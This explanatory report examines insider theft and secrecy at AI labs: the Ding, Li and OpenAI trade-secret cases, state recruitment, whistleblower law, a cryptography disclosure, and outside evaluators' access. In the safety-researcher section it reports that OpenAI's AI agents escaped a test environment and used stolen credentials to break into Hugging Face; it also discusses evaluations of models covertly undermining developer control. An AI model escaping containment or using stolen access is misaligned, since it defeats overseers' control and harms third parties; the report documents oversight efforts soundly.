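Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the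 earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

The signed statement did not protect Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must have done this after signing. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 stolen files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

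In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for trade-secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

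Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If he is right, a disorganised thief took files from one of the world's largest technology companies for a year before it noticed, and a more careful thief might have done better.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train its Grok models and had access to components of all the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI starting on 19 August.

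xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent exfiltration. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, and 10 days after Li's last day at work. The software recorded the transfer but evidently did not stop it. By the time anyone read the record, Li had signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

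In its complaint, xAI describes the files only in general terms, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" better than those in ChatGPT. xAI also claims they could save a competitor billions of dollars, though it had an incentive to make that estimate high. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), xAI accused Li of taking its "entire code base".

xAI says that Li admitted taking the files, in writing and in two meetings, with his lawyer present. It also says it couldn't examine the main account because Li had changed the password and claimed not to remember the new one. These statements come from one side of a lawsuit. Li's lawyer conceded that the court would issue a temporary restraining order, but objected that parts of it could force his client to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

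On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. A temporary order like this preserves the situation while a case continues and does not decide whether the defendant is liable.

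xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. The Daily Journal quotes Lin's first dismissal, in February 2026, in which she wrote that Li and another engineer, Fraiture, had moved source code to personal devices but that nothing indicated OpenAI "told or encouraged them to do so". At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so her remark about the source code isn't a finding against either man. She dismissed the amended lawsuit in June without allowing xAI another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

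### OpenAI's allegation about device files

In a court filing on 14 October 2026, OpenAI accused a former employee, whom it did not name, of sending more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. He had come from Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. He allegedly sent some of the files just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

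The files were about hardware and included images of an unreleased device, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). OpenAI found the transfers in an internal technical review. Neither account gives the review's date, but Apple's lawyers were already responding to the accusation on 12 October, so OpenAI took at most about four months to find the transfers.

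OpenAI also alleges that the man presented its product plans to senior Apple managers, including a vice president. Apple denies the claims. It says that it found no OpenAI files on its servers and that the phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the employee's work number. These points mainly concern whether anything reached Apple, so even if they are correct, the man could still have sent files to his own accounts. No court has ruled on either question.

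The filing is part of a larger dispute in which Apple had sued OpenAI in July, alleging that former Apple staff, including OpenAI's chief hardware officer, took hardware secrets with them. OpenAI disputes this but has agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. Stanciuc reports that the agreement also provides for forensic copies of the devices of 14 staff who may have Apple data. The trial will probably be in October 2027.

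### What the cases have in common

| | Ding at Google | Li at xAI | Former OpenAI employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Confidential files on AI data centres | Components across all of xAI's technology | Files on an unreleased device |
| Material | More than 1,000 files on chips and data-centre software | Source code and other AI technology (alleged) | More than 100 hardware files (alleged) |
| Route out | Personal cloud accounts | Personal storage (alleged) | Personal accounts (alleged) |
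| Job change | Began uploading three weeks before the first emails about a new job | Copied files three days before resigning (alleged) | Sent files on his last day (alleged) |
| Time to discovery | 19 months from the first upload | 17 days | About four months at most |
| What revealed it | News of his start-up, then a search of his network history | Routine review of security logs | Internal technical review |
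| Proved | Theft of trade secrets; Ding is appealing | The temporary order did not decide liability | Nothing so far |
| Disputed | His lawyer denied any use of the files; the judge overturned the espionage convictions | xAI says Li admitted the copying; his lawyer raised self-incrimination | Apple denies OpenAI's claims |

All three people allegedly used personal accounts or storage around the time of a job change. Labs therefore have reason to examine the weeks before a resignation, and exit procedures often focus on them. In Ding's case, that review would have come far too late, because he uploaded most of the files in the year after Rongshu approached him and stayed at Google for almost eight months after those uploads ended.

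The pattern may also partly reflect how companies find thieves. Companies check the activity of departing employees, so they are more likely to catch thieves who leave than thieves who stay. Logs can record a transfer to a personal account but may contain no trace of an employee photographing a screen. Many discovered cases would therefore involve departures and personal accounts even if other kinds of theft were just as common.

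Each company also had records that it eventually used to reconstruct the transfers. How soon it did so depended largely on when somebody examined them. xAI reviewed its logs routinely, while Google searched Ding's full history only after learning about his company. Behaviour monitoring could shorten that delay, but an alert sent after a transfer can't undo it.

None of the three accusations centres on model weights, which is consistent with the lack of any confirmed theft of weights. But these cases provide little evidence of how well two-person rules and other protections for weights would work against a determined employee.

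Three cases also can't show how often this happens. If companies discover half of all deliberate copying and take a tenth of the discovered cases to court, three public cases would represent 60 real ones. If they discover nine in ten and take half of those to court, three would represent about seven. Nobody knows which set of assumptions is closer to the truth, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people had access and for how long.

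A lab's decision to sue depends on more than how serious the theft was. Elon Musk's xAI was already in a bitter rivalry with OpenAI, and Apple had already sued OpenAI when OpenAI made its accusation. A lab on better terms with a competitor might settle privately, and a lab that feared embarrassment might tell nobody.

### Recruitment, coercion and placement by states

A foreign government can recruit an employee openly. The indictment describes Chinese talent programmes, which offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space in return for bringing their knowledge to China. Ding, whom a private start-up had already approached, applied to one in Shanghai in late 2023, writing that his product would help China build computing infrastructure that met international standards.

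Prosecutors argued that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. Judge Chhabria had earlier rejected Ding's argument that the espionage law covers only thefts that a government sponsors or coordinates, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore didn't need to show that Beijing had directed Ding, but they had to prove that he intended or knew that his actions would help the government. Chhabria found that they hadn't. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as seeing only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", which Ding had developed by late 2023.

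The ruling makes Ding a poor example of a state spy, though many accounts still present him as one. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described him in October as convicted of economic espionage, two months after Chhabria overturned those convictions. Someone acting for private gain can still serve a state's interests, since a company that Ding built with Google's designs could have sold computing power to government customers. In an internal memo from December 2023, Zhisuan said it intended to serve Chinese agencies and universities.

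Similar cases have occurred in the defence industry. The US Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* describes how Ji Wang stole sensitive research from his employer, planning to use it to start a business in China.

A state could also use the more direct methods on RAND's lists of threats, such as bribing or extorting employees, or getting its own candidates hired. The cases against Ding and Li contain no evidence of these three methods, and both men had worked at their companies for more than a year before the alleged copying began.

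Someone working for a state could be harder to find than either man. An employee passing secrets to an intelligence service has a reason to stay in the job, so checking people who resign may miss them. Someone acting under a threat may have no debts, grievance or job offer to attract attention. They also have a reason to hide the threat if they expect to be fired for reporting it.

A young company is particularly vulnerable to a state placing someone on its staff, because one person in a very small lab might have access to nearly everything. Li was one of about 20 engineers at xAI and could reach components across its whole system, whereas Google limited its most sensitive files to staff whose work required them. A background check would be of limited use if the candidate had real qualifications and no criminal record.

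No public case proves that a state has done this at a leading lab, but such operations rarely become public. A lab that discovers an agent may have good reasons to keep quiet while investigators work out who else is involved.

### What leavers remember

The restraining order against Li shows a limit of controls on files. Its ban on generative AI work was to last until xAI confirmed that it had deleted its confidential information from everything Li possessed, but deleting files would not remove Li's memory of how xAI trained Grok.

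Employees may be able to take insights with them from memory, without copying any files. A researcher who knows that a certain change to the training data produced a large improvement can explain it to new colleagues in a minute. Someone who remembers that an expensive experiment failed can steer a new employer away from repeating it, and the only visible sign will be that the employer chose different experiments.

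xAI's confidentiality agreement covers ideas and know-how, and it continues to apply after an employee leaves. The difficulty is in separating the company's secrets from the researcher's general skill. Former employees may not know where that line falls, especially if several labs have independently discovered the same method.

Ordinary hiring can bring some of this knowledge to a competitor. xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, but Lin found that this did not show misconduct by OpenAI. She also found that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects. If such questions counted as encouraging theft, she wrote, an employer could face liability whenever it asked about previous work. The ruling protects people's ability to change jobs, but it leaves labs with little legal protection when a candidate reveals slightly too much.

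Some employers have argued for a stronger rule, inevitable disclosure, which lets a court restrict someone's new job because they could hardly do it without using their old employer's secrets. California, where many leading AI companies are based, does not recognise this doctrine, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI against xAI.

### Trade-secret law as a deterrent

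The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue over stolen secrets. It protects information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because other people don't generally know it. A person can break the law by acquiring such information, even without using it, if they know or have reason to know that it was obtained improperly. A court can order the person not to use or disclose it.

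Criminal law adds the threat of prison. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years for each count, and economic espionage up to 15. Only the espionage charge requires a connection to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

Actual sentences vary widely. Ding received slightly less than a year. The US Department of Justice reported an 18-month sentence for Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive who took a secret from Google's self-driving car programme when he left Google. In a case outside AI, it reported a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files and pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology.

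These penalties could deter an employee who has a career and savings to lose. Financial penalties alone may be a weaker deterrent at an AI lab. Ding's restitution was less than 3% of what Li reportedly received for his xAI shares. A prison sentence or a ban on working in the field would matter more to someone with that much money, but only if they expected to get caught.

Confidentiality agreements mainly help a company after a theft. They make the employee's duties clear and help the company show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. A signed statement about deleting files can remind an honest departing employee to check an old laptop, but a dishonest one can easily use it to reassure the company. Ding signed a false statement of this kind, and xAI accuses Li of doing the same.

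A company may also struggle to prove that a competitor used its secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would have faced this problem if its lawsuit against OpenAI had continued. Outsiders can query a finished model, but its answers rarely reveal which training method the developer used. The evidence would have to come from the competitor's own code, messages and staff.

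Prosecution helps least when the recipient of the files is abroad. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped economic espionage charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years. The government can use sanctions instead, as it did in October against Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that had accepted Ding's company into its programme. VOA Chinese reports that Americans may no longer invest in them. None of the five had been a defendant at Ding's trial, so the sanctions reached people and money that the prosecution had not.

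Courts have even less power over a secret that has spread. If a thief publishes a training method and it becomes generally known, the method is no longer legally a trade secret. The company can still pursue the thief, but it can't make every competitor that has read about the method stop using it.

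## Safety findings and disclosure to outsiders

A lab can keep a training method secret without endangering outsiders, but a safety finding may put them at risk whether the lab publishes it or hides it. For example, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is useful to attackers, but a regulator or outside evaluator may need to know about it to judge whether the lab should be using the model.

Suppose a lab learns that its monitoring software misses one kind of forbidden behaviour a tenth of the time. The lab could publish that rate for evaluators and withhold the examples, which attackers would want, but readers would then have to trust that the lab had counted correctly.

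Secrecy can also hide a lab's own failures. In April 2023 OpenAI told its employees and board that a security breach had exposed internal discussions among its researchers. The public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it in 2024.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps web traffic, payments and messages private. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies have not said how long a full description of the weaknesses would be, but a mathematical attack can often fit in a few pages.

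Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI normally reports flaws in other people's software to the vendor or volunteer maintainers, so they can prepare a fix before attackers learn the details. But a weakness in widely used mathematics has no single vendor, and thousands of organisations may have to replace the affected systems.

The two companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The companies say such methods don't share the weaknesses.

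*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that eight technology companies supported faster migration that day. One of them was the internet company Cloudflare, whose head, Matthew Prince, wrote that it had received a briefing but that he couldn't give all the details yet.

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms. They did not explain each omission, but they said finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Naming an algorithm would reduce that time by showing attackers where to look.

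Restricting access to the written findings protects only partly, because a model that found a weakness once could find it again. The companies therefore tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography.

Even perfect security at both labs would not keep the secret forever, since other groups may discover it independently. If five other groups each had a 10% chance of doing so within six months, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027.

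The secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Nor can they check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the dates are secret. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has disclosed whether the weaknesses break any standard completely or only undermine some of its assumptions. In the days before the statement, people online speculated that the methods protecting banks and much of the web had already failed.

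In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, objects to how the government handled the disclosure. He argues that officials should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He also wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it may have its own uses for an undisclosed weakness. Briefing more experts would give the public a better check on the official account, but each could also leak the finding.

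Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already shut down AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. The companies argued in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cited a cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries.

Anthropic did publish another cryptographic finding. Johnson says it describes theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, but that the weaknesses are not serious enough to justify abandoning either algorithm. Other cryptographers can check that work, and attackers apparently gain little from it.

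### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quoted the company as saying they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Unlike the employees accused of taking files to a new business, they have not been publicly accused of acting for money.

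Korbak was the technical contact at OpenAI for METR, an independent evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate a July incident. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job.

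The three published their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It describes quite different circumstances for each of them:

- Korbak says he tried to follow the rules for working with METR while OpenAI was still writing them.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.
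- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

News summaries that describe the dispute as being about sharing secrets with a safety group therefore fit Korbak best. Wang's account doesn't involve an outside group. The three also deny giving *The Information* the material for an article about models that would be harder to monitor. They say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

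OpenAI disputes their version, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers had broken "clear policies". CBS News reported that the company also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not publish details of what each researcher had done, and without its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it punished serious breaches or conduct that managers had previously accepted.

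The main disagreement is over how clear the rules were. The letter admits that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on. If so, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule as OpenAI understood it. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to control what information was shared outside the company, since details of how its agents broke into another company could help someone repeat the attack.

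Strict enforcement can still deter useful reports. A researcher who sees a colleague lose their job after talking to METR may keep the next worrying result private. METR would then have only the material that managers chose to provide. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help both the company and its staff, as long as someone could update them quickly during an investigation.

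They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened. In November the company named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its work from inside.

### Whistleblower protection

AI lab employees complained about secrecy rules well before these dismissals. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

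California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits such agreements. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

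If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation.

The act doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the protected recipients, so a message to METR would not by itself be protected. An engineer with no safety duties who discovers a danger might fall outside the definition of a protected employee, and so might a contractor. In their letter, Korbak and his colleagues do not describe reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority. Balesni's discussions with senior managers might be closer to an internal report, but he presents them as part of his normal work.

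Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role who report a suspected violation of law to the government or a manager. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. Both require a suspected violation of law, but a lab can create a serious danger without breaking the law.

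OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) not to allow retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. It also says it runs an anonymous reporting line and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general. In an undated review, AIWI, an organisation that studies whistleblowing in AI, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a leading AI company. It noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

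Anonymity may offer little protection in a small team. If only four people have seen the results of a test, a manager can probably guess who reported them. Reporting anonymously also makes it harder for someone to show later that the company punished them for the report.

RAND treats whistleblower protection as part of security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it at ISL2. An employee who trusts an official reporting channel has less reason to send documents to a journalist when they see a danger, and can also use the channel to report colleagues who mishandle secrets. This reasoning is plausible, but no public data show how much such channels reduce leaks at AI labs.

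### Giving evaluators access to secrets

Evaluators used to test models mostly in their finished form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation, so it benefits if labs accept the argument. Still, testing a released model can't show how a company monitors the models it uses internally.

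In September 2026, leading labs promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his promise on 12 September. The first programme, which OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It involves Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

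The published terms show how OpenAI tries to protect its secrets while letting assessors report what they find. The details for Apollo come partly from its own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
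| OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, though not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit | May publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | May not publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| May tell the public | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

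The limit on what Transluce can publish applies to the models that outsiders are least able to examine. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks could arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If Transluce found a serious fault in such a model, it could not publish the findings. It could give them unredacted to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and any further action would depend on that committee.

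OpenAI also restricts conversations with Apollo by approving a list of employees who may speak freely with the team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This gives employees a clearer rule than Korbak says he had, but it also means a worried employee who isn't on the list can't discuss the problem with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

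Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access to Slack would let assessors read staff discussions, but it would also expose unrelated research and personal conversations. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

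Redaction lets evaluators examine more than they can publish. Anthropic heavily redacted the October assessment, but METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret.

The effect of redaction varies by subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The October assessment covered how fast AI was improving Anthropic's research, and evidence on that question is more likely to contain methods that competitors would want.

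Each arrangement also creates new insiders. An evaluator who works with several labs may hold secrets from all of them, as Mercor did. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, to reduce leaks through conversation and its computer systems. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who will work on its premises and provides their devices. This helps protect the material but also gives the company a say in who examines it.

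Evaluators who want more access later have to keep the lab's goodwill. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor can do useful work under these conditions, but a regulator would need stronger guarantees of independence before relying on its findings.

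## Which routes matter most at an AI lab

No AI lab publishes how often its staff send secrets to outside tools, so anyone estimating the risk has to start from data on ordinary companies and ask how a lab differs.

### How well company data apply to a lab

Lab staff probably use AI much more than the employees in those data. In Akamai's data, the heaviest 5% of users had at least four times as many AI conversations as the average user. If a typical lab employee uses AI as much as the lightest user in that top group, they have four times as many chances to reveal something as the average user.

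AI lab staff also write more code than most workforces. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) analysed about 22.5 million prompts and file uploads from the security vendor's customers. Code made up 30.3% of the sensitive data that the vendor's software detected, and legal and business material made up 38.5%. Code and research notes would probably make up a larger share at an AI lab.

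Researchers' habit of discussing their work openly adds to the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that researchers may not know which technical details their employer wants to protect. Company data don't cover this kind of leak.

Employees who have a better model at work have little reason to open a personal account elsewhere, which should reduce leaks. Leading labs use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, and Anthropic had an early version of Mythos for six weeks before announcing it.

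A good in-house model doesn't remove every reason to use unapproved tools, though. Harmonic Security also mentions usage limits on the company's tools, missing features and habit. A lab whose own model has fallen behind is even less protected, as reports of xAI staff using Claude suggest.

Labs probably spend more on security than most companies, and their staff know more about how AI services handle data, but that knowledge doesn't prevent every mistake. Akamai describes the interim CISA director's upload to ChatGPT as an error by a highly trained user doing routine work. One case can't show how much training helps on average.

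A smaller share of staff probably use unapproved accounts at a leading lab than elsewhere. But those who do are likely to send more, and a competitor would gain more from what they send.

### An estimate for a lab with 3,000 staff

A rough estimate of the harm from unapproved AI accounts multiplies five inputs:

harmful leaks per year = staff × share using unapproved accounts × uploads per person per year × share of uploads containing a real secret × chance that the secret reaches someone able to use it

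An upload can be a typed prompt, a paste or a file. A real secret is information that would help a competitor or an attacker. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical lab. Its last column shows how much the result changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input (all assumed) | Low | Middle | High | Leaks per year if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
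| Staff | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Fixed |
| Share using unapproved accounts | 5% | 15% | 30% | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Uploads per person per year | 50 | 200 | 1,500 | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| Share containing a real secret | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.009 to 0.9 |
| Chance of reaching someone able to use it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.0009 to 4.5 |
| Result: harmful leaks per year | 0.0000075 | 0.09 | 675 | |

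In the middle case, 450 people make 90,000 uploads a year, and 90 of those contain a real secret. If 1 in 1,000 of those 90 leads to a harmful leak, that makes 0.09 harmful leaks a year, or an average of one every 11 years.

The high value for unapproved accounts, 30%, is roughly the rate that Verizon's figures imply for ordinary companies. The middle value is half that because the lab has good models of its own.

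For uploads, the middle value is about 183 prompts, based on Akamai's averages of 36 conversations per user and 5.09 prompts per conversation. Akamai doesn't say what period the 36 conversations cover, so treating them as one year's total is another assumption. The high value is LayerX's 6.8 pastes a day over 220 working days, and the low value is about one upload a week.

The share containing a real secret is harder to estimate. Harmonic Security classed 579,113 of its 22,458,240 prompts and uploads (about 2.6%) as sensitive, but much of that was material such as contracts, which wouldn't help anyone build a better model. If research and technical documents made up 3.2% of Harmonic's sensitive items, as they did of the alerts in Verizon's data, they would account for 0.08% of all uploads, which rounds to the middle value of 0.1%. The high value is slightly more than the share of Harmonic's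 uploads that contained sensitive code (0.78%), which amounts to counting nearly all such code as real secrets.

A lab whose staff upload whole files would be closer to the high case. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reported that Harmonic Security found sensitive information in 4.4% of prompts but 22% of files in the second quarter of 2025. The share for files rose to 26.4% in the next quarter, according to Harmonic.

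There are no data for the last input. Its middle value assumes a 1% chance that a capable intruder copies the AI provider's stored chats while the secret is among them, and a 10% chance that the intruder then finds and understands the secret. The low value uses 0.1% and 1%, and the high value uses 10% and 50%.

The result depends mostly on this input. Moving it from its low to its high value changes the result 5,000-fold, compared with sixfold for the share of staff using unapproved accounts. A lab could replace the other inputs with figures from its own logs and a manual review of some uploads, but it can't do that for this one because it can't see what happens on another company's servers.

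The low and high results are outer limits because each requires every input to be at its extreme. The high case would mean losing nearly two usable secrets a day. That is hard to believe when no public case shows a competitor gaining from even one such upload, although a lab might never find out if a competitor did.

The average also doesn't show that the losses would probably come all at once. If one provider held all 90 secrets in the middle case, a single break-in could expose them together. The lab would then face a 1% chance each year of losing about nine secrets at once, which also averages 0.09 a year. A lab might therefore go decades without a loss and still face this risk.

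The estimate could be too low because the provider may compete with the AI lab, so a secret could reach someone able to use it without any intruder. If the provider's staff read and used one in 100 of the secrets, that alone would add 0.9 harmful leaks a year, ten times the middle result. There is no evidence that this happens. Or the estimate could be too high, because people may be more careful on personal accounts than the formula assumes. Harmonic Security found that free personal accounts carried only 16.9% of sensitive items, but it identified account types for only five providers and excluded paid personal plans from that figure.

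### What RAND's experts thought

The estimate covers one accidental route. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts to compare a wider range of attacks. They held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 participants, ten in person and ten working separately, and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Participants judged whether each technique was feasible for each class of attacker, and whether defences could reduce the threat. The RAND team combined their yes-or-no answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the scores for attackers with those for defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

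The experts ranked human intelligence first. This category includes bribing, deceiving or placing employees, and drawing secrets out of them in conversation. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, mainly because these routes depend on the defender's mistakes. Anthropic's two publishing errors in March 2026 fit that judgement, which the experts had made ten months earlier. There is less public evidence for ranking human intelligence first.

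Yes-or-no answers measure agreement among experts better than they measure risk. If all 20 participants think an attack has a 60% chance of success and answer yes, it gets the top score, just as it would if they all thought success was certain. If they all put the chance at 40% and answer no, it gets the bottom score.

RAND listed only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety, compared with eight in security engineering or leadership and three in human intelligence attacks. The group knew a lot about how attackers work but may have known less about how researchers share ideas or which ideas are valuable. Participants' professional backgrounds also affected their opinions. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for advanced physical protection, while most from intelligence work considered it essential.

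Readers can't check the rankings, because RAND doesn't appear to have published the full scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for the scores, but that appendix is about compartments. RAND's web page for the study doesn't list a separate file for them either.

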